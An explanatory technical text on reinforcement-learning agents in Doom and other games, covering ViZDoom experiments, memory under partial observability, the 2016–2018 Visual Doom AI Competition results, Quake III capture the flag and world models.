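ViZDoom joined the Farama Foundation in 2022, and researchers can now load a Doom scenario through Gymnasium, as they do with Cart Pole. According to its documentation, ViZDoom can also provide sound, labels for the objects in view, a list of everything in the level and the geometry of the map. ViZDoom's *Playing original Doom levels* describes environments made from the commercial game's levels. These environments include an overhead map and sound by default.

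These options let researchers remove one difficulty at a time. With object labels, an agent doesn't have to recognise a monster from its pixels, and with the map geometry, it can tell what lies behind a wall. Two agents "playing Doom" may therefore have received very different information.

ViZDoom's terminology can also mislead. As its *APIs and wrappers* explains, the platform is older than OpenAI Gym and calls observations "states", so a ViZDoom "state" may leave out most of what the term usually covers.

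### Shooting a stationary monster

Kempka and colleagues ran two experiments with deep Q-learning. The simpler one used the rectangular room with one stationary monster. The agent could sidestep left or right and shoot, but could not turn. It scored 101 points for killing the monster and lost 5 for each missed shot and 1 for every action. Each episode ended when the monster died or after 300 frames.

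The experiment also tested how often an agent should make decisions. An agent that skips four frames chooses an action, repeats it during the skipped frames and then looks again. Every agent made the same number of decisions in training. The table gives each agent's average score at its own decision rate, with the standard deviation, and its score when it had to decide on every frame.

| Frames skipped in training | Score at the same rate | Score when deciding on every frame | Training episodes |
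|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.5 ± 74.9 | 51.5 | 6,961 |
| 1 | 69.0 ± 34.2 | 69.2 | 29,378 |
| 4 | 82.2 ± 9.4 | 81.3 | 104,796 |
| 10 | 80.1 ± 10.5 | 75.0 | 171,070 |
| 20 | 74.2 ± 15.0 | 73.3 | 240,956 |
| 40 | 56.2 ± 39.7 | 68.4 | 308,602 |

The best agent skipped four frames between decisions and averaged 82.2 points. Since a kill is worth 101 points, it lost about 19 per episode to movement, missed shots and any failures to make the kill. It scored almost as well when it had to decide on every frame, but the agent trained that way averaged only 51.5. This suggests that deciding on every frame made the task harder to learn, even though a trained agent could still play well that way.

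Skipping frames may have helped for at least two reasons. With the same number of decisions, the agent that skipped four frames saw five times as much of the game and played 15 times as many episodes. Repeating an action also moves the agent further, whereas random steps to the left and right mostly cancel out, as random pushes do in Mountain Car. The experiment does not separate these effects. At 40 skipped frames, the agent acted less than once a second and became clumsy, so its score rose when it could act more often.

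Kempka and colleagues described this scenario as closer to a 2D arcade game than to a true 3D world. The agent never turns and the monster never moves, so the monster's position in the image is nearly all the agent needs to know. The result shows that an agent could learn to aim from pixels, but it provides little evidence about navigation or memory.

### Surviving in an acid maze

In the other experiment, health gathering, the agent had to navigate a maze whose acid floor steadily drained its health. It started at a random point. Medikits restored health and blue vials of poison reduced it, and both appeared at random places during the episode. The agent could turn and walk forwards or backwards.

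The agent earned 1 point for every tick of the game clock, which ran at 35 ticks per second, and lost 100 points for dying. An episode lasted at most one minute, so the maximum score was 2,100. An agent that stood still scored 284, which implies that it died after 384 ticks, or about 11 seconds.

A medikit raises this score only later, by letting the agent survive for more ticks. Kempka and colleagues therefore gave the agent 100 points for each medikit during training and took away 100 for each vial. These extra rewards, known as shaping rewards, did not count towards the final score, but they removed much of the difficulty of delayed reward.

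After a million decisions and 29 hours of computation, including the tests, the agent averaged about 1,300 points, 56% of the way from the score for standing still to the maximum. It occasionally reached a perfect score, but from some starting positions it still survived no longer than a random player. It headed for medikits, avoided vials somewhat clumsily and backed out of dead ends. But it often hesitated, turning left and right on the spot, which Kempka and colleagues considered the most likely cause of its lost points.

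The average was still rising slowly at the end of training, so more training might have helped. But performance briefly collapsed three times, for reasons Kempka and colleagues could not identify. They say the scenario demands a lot of focus even from a human player, because medikits are scarce, but they give no human score.

### Two identical views

In health gathering, the agent's current image may not show which way it should go. Suppose the agent stands at a junction facing a blank wall, with one corridor to its left and another to its right. It has already searched one corridor and found nothing, and the other contains a medikit. The medikit is on the left in half of all episodes and on the right in the rest, but the image at the junction is the same in both cases.

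An agent that acts only on the current image must use the same policy in both cases. Let $p$ be its probability of turning right. After each wrong turn, it walks down the empty corridor, comes back and faces the same wall again. If the medikit is on the right, the agent makes $(1-p)/p$ wasted trips on average. If it is on the left, the average is $p/(1-p)$. Over both cases, the expected number of wasted trips is

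$$W(p) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1-p}{p} + \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The minimum average is one wasted trip, at $p = 0.5$. An agent that turns right 90% of the time does well in half of the episodes but averages about 4.6 wasted trips, and one that always turns right never finds a medikit on the left. If a trip takes 100 ticks, the best memoryless policy wastes about a quarter of the time the agent can survive without a medikit. An agent that remembers which corridor it has searched wastes none. A sharper image or a better vision network would not help the memoryless agent, because the current image does not show which corridor it has already searched.

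Kempka and colleagues gave their agent a simple memory by feeding it its last four observations. The agent skipped ten frames between decisions, so these covered slightly less than a second, which is enough to see which way something is moving. At the junction, this memory would help only if the agent had left the empty corridor within the last second. Such a short memory might also explain the hesitation, since the agent soon forgets what it saw before it turned. But an agent can also hesitate because it rates two actions as almost equally good.

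### Cart Pole from pixels

Cart Pole can be used to study learning from images without a 3D world. In *Deep Active Inference for Partially Observable MDPs*, van der Himst and Lanillos (2020) trained DQN and an active-inference agent on the 500-step version, using either the usual four numbers or a small colour image of 9,435 values as input. The physics, actions and rewards stayed the same. Each agent was tested in ten runs of 5,000 episodes.

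Both kinds of agent learned from the image, but less successfully than from the four numbers. The active-inference agent clearly beat DQN when given the numbers, but the two did about equally well with the image, even though the active-inference agent had been trained beforehand to compress and reconstruct such images.

Other things changed along with the form of the input. Van der Himst and Lanillos cropped the image so that the cart stayed in the middle until it came near the edge of the track, so over most of the track the agent could not see how far the cart was from the centre. A single image also doesn't show either velocity, although the active-inference agent received the last four images and could estimate how fast the pole was moving. The networks differed too. DQN needed only 384 connection weights for the four numbers, but one layer of its image network had about two million,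 and that network learned with steps a hundred times smaller. The comparison shows that the same physics can become harder to control through an image, but not how much of the difficulty comes from the pixels themselves.

Later results suggest that learning from pixels need not lower an agent's final score much. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built a version of Cart Pole in which the image contains everything the agent needs. Their best agent scored 0.99 out of 1. The benchmark runs on graphics processors and produces images about 10,000 times as fast as the usual Atari games, so agents can practise far more.

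Training can still take a long time. *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy et al., 2023) cites evidence that agents take about ten times as long to learn from pixels as from state variables. It also notes that some agents in 3D benchmarks needed hundreds of billions of steps, or several weeks on a graphics processor.

An agent can also act in a 3D world without seeing it as pixels. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four language-model agents the goal of defeating the game's final dragon. The agents controlled their players by writing programs with Mineflayer, a software library for Minecraft bots. They succeeded after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. The run tested planning and coordination, but not learning to act from first-person images.

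### Hiding information without a 3D world

POPGym hides information from the agent but keeps the observations small instead of adding pixels. Its 15 tasks include card games, number puzzles and 2D mazes. Morad and colleagues used them to compare 13 types of network, most with memory. Each agent trained with PPO for 15 million steps (10 million for one network type), and most took no more than a few hours on an ordinary graphics card.

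In one Cart Pole task, the agent receives only the velocities of the cart and pole, so it has to add up their movements to track the cart's position and the pole's angle. In the easy version with added noise, a GRU, a common recurrent network, scored 0.995 out of 1, while a network without memory scored 0.515. At medium difficulty, the scores were 0.642 and 0.302.

But an agent can score well without recovering the hidden state. In the version without noise, a memoryless network that was also given the current step number almost solved the easy setting. Morad and colleagues had not expected this, because the step number is not enough to work out the position or the angle. It does let a policy change over time, which can sometimes replace memory. At the junction in the Doom example, an agent given the step number could turn right on early visits and left on later ones, so it would not repeat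 the same mistake forever.

The memoryless network had the best score on almost every maze task. This was a bigger surprise, because the agent could see only the squares next to it and navigation is the usual reason for testing memory in 3D worlds. In the hardest version of a task that rewards visiting new squares, the memoryless network scored 0.858, while an LSTM, another standard recurrent network, scored −0.206.

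Morad and colleagues suggest that the memoryless agents follow walls. Keeping a wall on one side leads an agent through every part of a maze that has no loops. In a maze with loops, a strict wall-follower can circle forever, but a policy with some randomness eventually breaks out. The mazes in POPGym are two-dimensional, so the result does not prove that agents in Doom also follow walls. But it means a good score in a first-person maze is weak evidence of memory unless a memoryless agent does worse in the same maze.

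### Comparing a task with its fully observed twin

Morad and colleagues did not compare their tasks with fully observed versions, so their results don't show how much an agent loses because information is missing. Wang and colleagues built POPGym Arcade to measure this. Each of its ten games comes in a fully observed and a partially observed version, with the same underlying dynamics, actions and image size. They define the observability gap as the difference in return for the same type of agent, trained on each version:

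$$\text{Gap} = J_{\text{full}}(\text{memory}) - J_{\text{partial}}(\text{memory})$$

The table gives the results on the easy settings for the LRU, the memory network with the best overall return.

| Game | Fully observed | Partially observed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Minesweeper | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Breakout | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Skittles | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
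| Navigator | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Tetris | −0.99 | −0.99 | 0.00 |

Missing information did not reduce the agent's return in Cart Pole, but it cut the return by about half in Navigator, a game about finding a path. It did not reduce the return in Tetris either, but there the agent failed even when it could see everything. Tetris is therefore hard for these agents for some other reason, and readers could not tell this from the partially observed score alone.

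The gap also depends on the agent. On the hard setting of Cart Pole, the LRU lost only 0.02, while another memory network, MinGRU, dropped from 0.88 to 0.54. Part of the gap may be unavoidable in some games, because an agent that has to explore to learn the map can't match the return of one that sees the map from the start, even with perfect memory.

Adding memory can have a cost of its own. Wang and colleagues measure this on the fully observed version, where the agent has nothing to remember, and call it memory bias:

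$$\text{Bias} = J_{\text{full}}(\text{memory}) - J_{\text{full}}(\text{no memory})$$

Combining the two definitions splits the partially observed return into three parts:

$$J_{\text{partial}}(\text{memory}) = J_{\text{full}}(\text{no memory}) + \text{Bias} - \text{Gap}$$

The GDN and MinGRU networks had almost the same average return on the partially observed games, 0.469 and 0.471. GDN's gap was 0.090 smaller, so it lost less when information was missing, but its bias was 0.091 worse, which cancelled the advantage. Ranked by return alone, they would look equally good at remembering.

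The bias was negative on average for all the memory networks in the study. In the walking-robot experiments by Tao and colleagues, by contrast, networks with memory often beat memoryless ones that received the full state. The task and the training method therefore seem to affect whether memory helps or hurts for reasons unrelated to missing information.

Wang and colleagues also found a possible cause of the harm. Old images influenced their trained agents' value estimates even when the current image contained everything relevant. In Cart Pole, adding noise to a single image could change the agent's action 50 or 100 steps later. If an agent needs memory to get through a Doom maze, one unusual image might likewise affect its choices long after leaving the screen.

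### Craftax is hard without being 3D

Craftax, a 2D game inspired by the dungeon game NetHack, shows that exploration and delayed reward can be difficult even without a first-person view. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and armour, learns spells and fights its way down to a final boss on dungeon level 8. It gets a reward the first time it earns each of 67 achievements in an episode.

*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes an agent that reached the sixth dungeon level and a return of 162, or 71% of the maximum. It learned from scratch with PPO and an LSTM and needed 20 billion steps, while Kempka's agent in health gathering had a million.

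Cornelisse measured how hard the rewards are to find by running an untrained network, which acted almost at random, for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps. It placed a stone in about 1% of episodes and entered the dungeon in about 0.4%, but it never earned 53 of the 67 achievements. Cornelisse concludes that an agent must learn something before it can earn those 53.

That conclusion may be too strong for the rarer achievements near the start of the game. An event with a probability of 0.3% per episode has about a 5% chance of never occurring in 1,000 episodes. Training for 20 billion steps is two million episodes of 10,000 steps each, so even an event with a probability of one in 100,000 per episode would occur about 20 times. The conclusion is much safer for the later achievements, because they depend on a long chain of earlier ones, and an agent that can't yet survive in the dungeon will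 not meet the final boss by luck.

Cornelisse identifies two main sources of difficulty. One is planning over long periods. For example, gathering material for armour exposes the agent to monsters now but makes it safer in the dungeon later. The other is credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions led to a reward. An episode can last 100,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 0.00004 of its full value, so the agent has almost no reason to prepare for it.

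Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) introduced Craftax together with a simpler version, Craftax-Classic, which is a fast rewrite of the earlier game Crafter. On Craftax-Classic, PPO averaged 90% of the best possible reward after a billion steps. Cornelisse's agent reached 71% on the full game with 20 times as many steps. Both games are two-dimensional, so the extra difficulty must come from the full game's longer and more complex task.

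Craftax does not isolate exploration completely, because the agent also sees only the part of the map around it. But it is fast enough for experiments on this scale. Matthews and colleagues ran their billion steps, including the learning, in under an hour on one graphics processor. At 7,000 frames per second, a single copy of ViZDoom would need 33 days just to render the 20 billion steps that Cornelisse's agent used.

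## What counts as success in Doom?

A Doom match between programs has no fixed score that counts as success, because the score depends on the opponents, the map and the rules. In 2016 a program called F1 won one track of the Visual Doom AI Competition with an average of 51 points per match. The organisers entered it again in 2017, and it averaged 16. In contrast, a policy solves version 1 of Cart Pole if it averages 475 steps, and anyone can repeat that test because the physics stays the same and there is no opponent.

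Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski (2018), in *ViZDoom Competitions*, describe both years of the competition, which they ran at the Computational Intelligence and Games (CIG) conference. The format was deathmatch, in which every player fights all the others and returns to the map after dying. Players score in frags:

$$\text{frags} = \text{opponents killed} - \text{suicides}$$

A suicide is any death in which a player kills itself, for example with its own rocket. One 2016 entry, Ivomi, killed opponents 149 times and itself 727 times, for a score of −578.

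### Rules and results

Teams could train their programs, or bots, however they liked, including with ViZDoom's depth images and object labels. During a match, a bot received only the screen image and the numbers shown on it, such as health and ammunition. Matches ran in real time, and each bot ran on its own computer.

On the first track, teams knew the map in advance. The only weapon was a rocket launcher, and the spaces were narrow, so a rocket that hit a wall could kill an opponent standing nearby or the bot that fired it. On the second track, the bots played on maps they had never seen. They started with a pistol and had to find better weapons. The organisers built three maps for this track in 2016. In 2017 they chose five at random from 88 that Doom players had made. Each track had 12 matches in 2016 and 10 in 2017, and each match lasted ten minutes.

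| Track | Bot | Frags | Kills | Suicides | Deaths | Frags per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, known map | F1 | 559 | 597 | 38 | 413 | 1.35 |
| | Arnold | 413 | 532 | 119 | 217 | 1.90 |
| | Clyde | 393 | 476 | 83 | 509 | 0.77 |
| 2016, unseen maps | IntelAct | 256 | 297 | 41 | 83 | 3.08 |
| | Arnold | 164 | 167 | 3 | 5 | 32.8 |
| | TUHO | 51 | 73 | 22 | 77 | 0.66 |
| 2017, known map | Marvin | 248 | 315 | 67 | 213 | 1.16 |
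| | Arnold2 | 245 | 314 | 69 | 291 | 0.84 |
| | Axon | 215 | 252 | 37 | 278 | 0.77 |
| 2017, unseen maps | Arnold4 | 275 | 275 | 0 | 220 | 1.25 |
| | YanShi | 273 | 275 | 2 | 186 | 1.47 |
| | IntelAct | 221 | 241 | 20 | 247 | 0.89 |

Much of F1's decline in 2017 came from a new rule that made dead bots wait ten seconds before returning, where in 2016 they had returned at once. F1 died 290 times, so it spent about 48 of its 100 minutes waiting. Most of its opponents were out of play for about as long, which left it fewer targets. The opponents had also improved, and F1 finished fifth with 164 frags.

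The same rule rewarded survival. Marvin was less accurate than Arnold2, but it collected far more health packs and armour and died less often. It therefore played for about 13 minutes longer, and it won by three frags.

### What the winning bots had learned

F1 learned with A3C, a version of A2C that runs many copies of the game in parallel. Wu and Tian (2017), in *Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning*, report that training directly on the competition map against eight of Doom's built-in bots did not work. Instead, they started F1 on a plain square map with four pillars, against slow opponents with little health. They made the opponents faster and tougher as F1 improved, then moved it to the competition map.

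F1 received only the last four frames, along with enlarged copies of their centres to help it aim, and stored nothing from earlier frames. On the competition map it averaged 10.34 frags per two-minute game against built-in bots. When Wu and Tian replaced the four frames with four copies of the newest one, the average fell to 8.50, and when they reversed the order of the frames it fell to 2.39. F1's performance therefore depended on information about how things moved across the four frames.

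Wu and Tian also wrote rules, applied after training, that made F1 turn faster and freed it when it got stuck behind an obstacle. The rules raised its average score by 19%, from 8.66 frags. F1 beat Arnold by 35% in the competition, so it would probably have won without them, though by a smaller margin.

IntelAct learned to predict what each action would do to a set of measurements, such as its health and ammunition. It then chose the action with the best weighted sum:

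$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \sum_i g_i\, \hat m_i(a)$$

Here $\hat m_i(a)$ is the predicted future value of measurement $i$ after action $a$, and the weight $g_i$ sets how much that measurement matters. The weights can change during play without retraining, for instance to make a wounded bot more cautious. The team's announcement, *Visual Doom AI Competition* on vladlen.info, describes the model as trained "from pixels to actions" without human gameplay, but according to Wydmuch and colleagues, weapon selection was hand-coded.

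Arnold used one network to move around the map and another to fight. *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced it, explains that the first version of the agent fired constantly and relied on enemies walking into the shots. A small penalty for wasted ammunition changed nothing, and a large one stopped the agent from firing at all. The researchers then trained the fighting network to also predict whether an enemy was on the screen, with the game's internal data supplying the correct answers. The agent's best ratio of kills to deaths rose from below 2 to above 4.

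Handwritten parts were just as common in 2017. Marvin learned first by imitating recordings of human games and then by playing against built-in bots, but a handwritten aiming routine took over when its network's confidence was low. A handwritten rule made Arnold2 and Arnold4 run straight ahead if they had stood still for about a second. YanShi combined an object detector, a method for mapping its surroundings, a search algorithm and handwritten rules with code from the 2016 winners.

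The frag count ranks complete bots, so it's poor evidence about which learning algorithm works best. YanShi, which used IntelAct's code, beat IntelAct by 52 frags on the unseen maps. YanShi's team had added several parts at once, and something among them probably helped, but the result doesn't show which.

### How much a narrow win means

Wu and Tian list the scores of the top three bots in each match on the known map in 2016. Arnold finished 20 frags ahead of Clyde, but each outscored the other in five of the ten matches they both played.

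The match scores also give a rough estimate of the role of luck. If two bots' scores vary from match to match with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and the matches are independent, the difference between their totals over $n$ matches has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{n\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}$$

For Arnold and Clyde this is about 25 frags, which is more than the gap between them. For F1 and Arnold it is about 22 frags, and the gap was 146. F1 was clearly the best bot on that map against those opponents, but either Arnold or Clyde could have finished second.

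The 2017 margins were far smaller. Even if each bot's score had varied by only two frags per match, the difference between two bots' totals over ten matches would typically have varied by about nine. Marvin's lead of three frags and Arnold4's lead of two are therefore effectively ties, except for awarding the prize.

Arnold4's win also depended on which maps the organisers drew. YanShi scored more on three of the five maps, and Arnold4 made up the difference mainly on the fourth map, with 84 kills to 56. Without that map, YanShi would have won 217 to 191. YanShi also had more frags per death.

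The two bots competed again in the 2018 multiplayer contest, on ten new maps. AIcrowd's *Visual Doom AI Competition 2018* lists 128 frags for Arnold4, 117 for YanShi and 95 for IntelAct, the same order as the year before. Arnold4 outscored YanShi on seven of the ten maps, but if the two bots were equally good, it would still do so on at least seven about one time in six. Marvin's author wrote the winning bot, Marv2in, which scored 342.

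### The bot that crouched

In 2016, Arnold scored 32.8 frags per death on the unseen maps, by far the highest ratio in the table. It died five times in two hours. Three of those deaths were suicides, so opponents killed it twice, compared with 42 times for IntelAct.

Arnold crouched all the time, a behavior that was hardcoded rather than learned. No bot in 2016 could aim up or down, so many shots that would have hit a standing player missed Arnold. The other bots had probably never met a crouching player in training.

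The organisers disabled crouching in 2017, though they said it would arguably have been an achievement if an agent had learned to crouch effectively on its own. Arnold4 then managed only 1.25 frags per death, partly because of the ban. The 2017 maps were also smaller, so bots met more often, and some opponents, including Marvin and YanShi, could now aim vertically.

Arnold's paper reports that the bot had the highest ratio of kills to deaths in the competition. The paper also gives the number of kills, because a bot can raise its ratio by "camping", or waiting in one spot for enemies to come past. Frags ignore deaths inflicted by others, so they reward a reckless bot that kills often and dies often. The ten-second wait was partly meant to correct this.

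### Firing at walls

For 2017 the organisers added two measures of what the bots were shooting at:

$$\text{shooting precision} = \frac{\text{attacks that damaged an opponent}}{\text{all attacks}}$$

$$\text{detection precision} = \frac{\text{attacks made with an opponent in view}}{\text{all attacks}}$$

People miss often, but they rarely fire when nobody is there, so their detection precision is usually close to 100%. On the known map, Arnold2 had the highest precision among the bots, at 64%, while TBoy, which finished fourth, had only 35%. Most of TBoy's 1,901 attacks were at empty space or walls.

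Some bots behaved very differently from one unseen map to another. Turmio had an opponent in view for 76% of its attacks on the fourth map but for only 8% on the first, where it attacked 873 times and killed 12 opponents. Wydmuch and colleagues saw certain wall textures make some bots fire wildly, apparently because the bots had not seen those textures in training. Such a bot can still have a high frag count on maps with familiar walls.

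The habit is also dangerous with a rocket launcher, and Wydmuch and colleagues link it to the high number of suicides. They were disappointed that suicides on the known map had not become rarer since 2016. Leaving out Ivomi, the rate was indeed about 0.9 suicides per minute of actual play in both years. In raw totals, the typical bot killed itself about half as often in 2017, but it also spent nearly half of each match waiting to return to play.

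An attack can do damage even when no opponent is in view. On the fifth unseen map, 45.5% of Turmio's attacks did damage, but an opponent was in view for only 43.6% of them. A few must therefore have hit someone out of sight, perhaps with the blast from a rocket. Detection precision, the share of attacks made with an opponent in view, also measures a different skill from the share that do damage. YanShi had the highest detection precision on the unseen maps, at 76%, but only 26% of its attacks did damage, compared with 31% for Arnold4, whose precision was 55%.

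### Why the two tracks don't measure generalisation

In 2016, the first track used a known map and the second used unseen maps. Arnold's total fell from 413 frags on the first track to 164 on the second, but the drop can't be attributed to the unseen maps alone, because the second track also had larger maps, other weapons and different opponents. The two winners, F1 and IntelAct, never played each other that year because F1 entered only the first track and IntelAct only the second.

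Marvin picked up 626 health packs and pieces of armour on the known map in 2017 but only 30 on the unseen maps, which had fewer of them. Its score fell from 248 to 193, and it dropped from first place to fourth. Wydmuch and colleagues think the shortage may have contributed to the drop. A bot that relies on armour would do worse on such maps even if it had trained on them.

The Arnold paper describes a cleaner experiment, with ten training maps, three test maps and the same rules and kinds of opponent throughout. Even so, whether the agent did better or worse on the test maps depends on the measure. In 15 minutes of play, it averaged 67 kills on the training maps and 43 on the test maps, but its ratio of kills to deaths rose from 4.6 to 6.9. The test maps were easier in at least one respect, because they had fewer stairs and changes of height, and the agent had never learned to look up or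 down.

### Bots against people

The same paper concludes that Arnold outperformed people. Twenty human players each faced it for five minutes on a known map with rocket launchers. Arnold averaged 8.0 kills and 6.0 deaths, while the human players averaged 5.5 kills and 11.2 deaths, including 3.2 suicides.

The organisers, by contrast, wrote that no bot in 2016 came close to human competence. They added that one organiser could consistently beat every 2017 bot by a wide margin, though it took effort and concentration. The two findings are compatible because the paper compares Arnold with an average player on a small map where accurate, fast shooting matters most, while the organisers had an experienced player in mind.

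In 2016 the bots often circled one place until a target appeared, and they didn't try to dodge rockets. By 2017 some could sidestep effectively, but when an opponent left the screen, the bots usually didn't try to follow, as if they had no memory of it. A strong human player can exploit such habits in a way that a bot with the same habits can't.

### Finishing a level

Wydmuch and colleagues considered deathmatch easier than Doom's original single-player levels. A deathmatch bot can score without reaching any particular place, while single-player levels require finding keys and switches, remembering which doors they open, and working out a route through a much larger map.

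In 2018 the competition's organisers replaced the known-map track with a contest to finish randomly generated levels as fast as possible. Each level had a five-minute limit, and dying sent the bot back to the start without resetting the clock. The single-player page of AIcrowd's *Visual Doom AI Competition 2018* gives the results for four finalists on ten new levels that the organisers classed as easy. The winner, TSAIL, finished seven levels, two others finished five each, and the fourth finished three. No other finalist finished any of the three levels that TSAIL missed. In *CIG 2018 Competition Results*, Wydmuch (2018) wrote that the single-player track "seems tougher for now".

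Song (2019) describes the winning method in *Playing FPS Games with Environment-Aware Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. A "manager" policy chooses among several skills, and "worker" policies learn to carry them out, with extra rewards for exploring.

TSAIL won only after a second evaluation. Many levels began in a small room with a door, and the team had hardcoded an exit routine that assumed the bot would start directly in front of the door. The evaluation system added an invisible observer as a second player, which shifted the bot slightly to the right, so the routine failed. Wydmuch (2018) explains in *CIG 2018 Re-evaluation of Track 1* that most of the other bots also struggled to leave the room. The organisers wanted to test navigation, so they removed the door and front wall from six levels and ran the finalists again. TSAIL had come second in the first evaluation by finishing three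 levels, and it now finished seven.

### Beating the built-in bots every time

Later agents practised far more. *Sample Factory* (Petrenko, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a system that trains agents on more than 100,000 game frames per second on a single machine. Its agents trained for deathmatches and one-on-one duels on large maps popular for competitive play. They had nearly all the controls of a human player, including opening doors and switching weapons. They saw the screen and a few numbers such as health, while the built-in bots they fought had full access to the state of the game.

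The agents won every match against these bots at the highest difficulty. In four minutes they averaged 80.5 kills to 12.6 in deathmatch and 34.7 to 3.6 in duels.

Once agents won 100% of their matches against the built-in bots, those matches could no longer show which agent was better. Petrenko and colleagues therefore trained a second group of eight agents to duel against each other. Each agent trained for 2.5 billion frames, or about 18 years of game time for the whole group. The best of them then played 100 matches against the best agent trained on the bots, winning 78, losing 3 and drawing 19. Petrenko and colleagues concluded that the bot-trained agent had overfitted to one type of opponent, which its perfect record against the bots had hidden.

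They say their agents still played worse than expert humans, partly because the agents could not hear. An expert can hear an opponent fire or pick up ammunition and work out where the noise came from.

### Capture the flag in Quake III

By then, agents had beaten strong human players at a different first-person game. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018; published in *Science* in 2019). Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can "tag" opponents to send them back to their base.

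Every game took place on a newly generated map. Thirty agents trained together, with changing teammates and opponents, and each developed its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag. Jaderberg and colleagues rated players with a version of Elo, the chess rating system, which, unlike a frag count, gives more credit for beating a stronger opponent.

On maps that neither side had seen, a team of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents. Jaderberg and colleagues then had two professional game testers play repeatedly against a fixed pair of agents to look for weaknesses. After 12 hours of practice, the testers won 25% of games and drew about 6%. This is a harder test than a tournament between strangers, because the testers could study the agents, which had stopped learning.

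Part of the agents' advantage came from faster reactions and more accurate tagging. They responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their tagging attempts succeeded, compared with 48% for people. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents won less often but still more often than people. Human players had the advantage at long range, where their sharper image and finer controls helped.

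Unlike the early Doom bots, these agents clearly used memory. Once an agent had found the entrances to both bases on an indoor map, it most often recalled memories formed at those entrances. The result still doesn't show how agents compare with experts at Doom, because tagging and flag-carrying reward different skills from a duel, and the game had different weapons and maps.

### A small model against language models

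*Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (Golchinfar, Vaziri and Marquardt, 2026) reports the most lopsided recent score. It compares four large language models with a network that has 1.3 million parameters, or adjustable weights, and takes 31 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor. They were tested in a ViZDoom scenario in which enemies approach the player from all sides of a round arena.

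| Model | Episodes | Kills | Average survival (seconds of game time) | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Doom model | 10 | 178 | 44 | 0.03 s |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 10 | 8 | 9 | 0.9 s |
| Nemotron-120B | 5 | 3 | 10 | 8.9 s |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 | 2 | 10 | 13.3 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 0 | 12 | 0.6 s |

The small model learned to predict which keys a person would press from about two hours of Golchinfar playing this same scenario, not by reinforcement. It chose the same main action as the human player on 58% of the frames held out from training. A handwritten rule then added a shot whenever the network rated shooting at least three quarters as likely as its top choice. The language models had no training on the task.

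The models received text instead of the screen image. A program turned each frame into a grid of 40 by 25 characters, with brighter characters for brighter parts of the picture, and added the distance to whatever each character showed. The competition had not allowed bots to use distance data during matches, so the 178 kills can't be compared with the frag counts from 2016 to 2018.

Golchinfar and colleagues argue that text favours language models because they handle it best, but also explain why this particular text suits them badly. A language model usually merges common runs of characters into single units before processing them, so a row of dots may no longer correspond to separate positions on the screen. The small model reads one character at a time, which keeps the layout intact. The experiment doesn't show how the four language models would have done with images, which they could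 all accept.

The instructions also handicapped the language models because they described the characters and available actions but didn't include the goal of killing enemies or staying alive. GPT-4o-mini mostly turned on the spot, and Golchinfar and colleagues attribute this to the missing goal. The language models also received each frame as a new request, with no record of earlier ones. The small model saw only one frame at a time too, but it had learned from human play what to do in each situation.

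Speed made the comparison even more uneven. Nemotron survived for about ten seconds of game time and needed nearly nine seconds to make a decision. If the game kept running during that time, Nemotron could make only about one decision per episode.

In a second test, every agent made a decision only once per 20 frames, or about every 0.6 seconds. The small model's total fell from 178 kills to 10, while Gemini Flash Lite got 5. The small model had learned from a person's actions recorded every four frames, and having to hold each action five times as long probably made it overshoot when it turned to aim. The two slowest language models still needed 12 and 27 seconds per decision.

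The experiment shows that two hours of one person's play can be enough to train a tiny network for a single arena. Golchinfar and colleagues say that other Doom levels would require more training data. Even the figures at the bottom of the screen have to stay where they were in training, because removing them changes the text the network reads.

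## Can an agent reconstruct the dynamics of a 3D world?

An agent can learn enough of a 3D world's dynamics to practise in its own model of that world and then do well in the real game. Researchers showed this for a small Doom scenario in 2018 and have since shown it for parts of Minecraft. However, these models tend to be reliable only in situations that resemble their training data, whereas a fitted equation for Mountain Car holds almost everywhere on the track. Their predictions also don't account for anything that happened more than a few seconds earlier.

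The starting point also differs, because in Doom the agent has to discover from the pixels that fireballs exist before it can learn how they move.

### From frames to imagined practice

A typical world model for a video game works in four steps:

1. An encoder network compresses each frame $x_t$ into a short code $z_t$. A decoder network tries to rebuild the frame from the code, and both improve by reducing the difference between the rebuilt frame and the original.
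2. Another network carries a memory state $h_t$ from one step to the next, updating it with each new code and action.
3. From the memory state, the model predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode ends.
4. The policy practises inside the model. It chooses an action, the model predicts what follows, and the policy chooses again. The agent learns from the predicted rewards while the game itself is not running.

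In DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the central equations are

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \ \text{ when playing}, \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t) \ \text{ when imagining}$$

The agent computes the code from the memory state and the real frame when it plays, and from the memory state alone when it imagines, because it then has no frame. Training brings the distributions $q$ and $p$ closer together, so that predicted codes resemble those computed from real frames. The policy receives $h_t$ and $z_t$ in both cases, so a policy learned in the model works in the game without changes.

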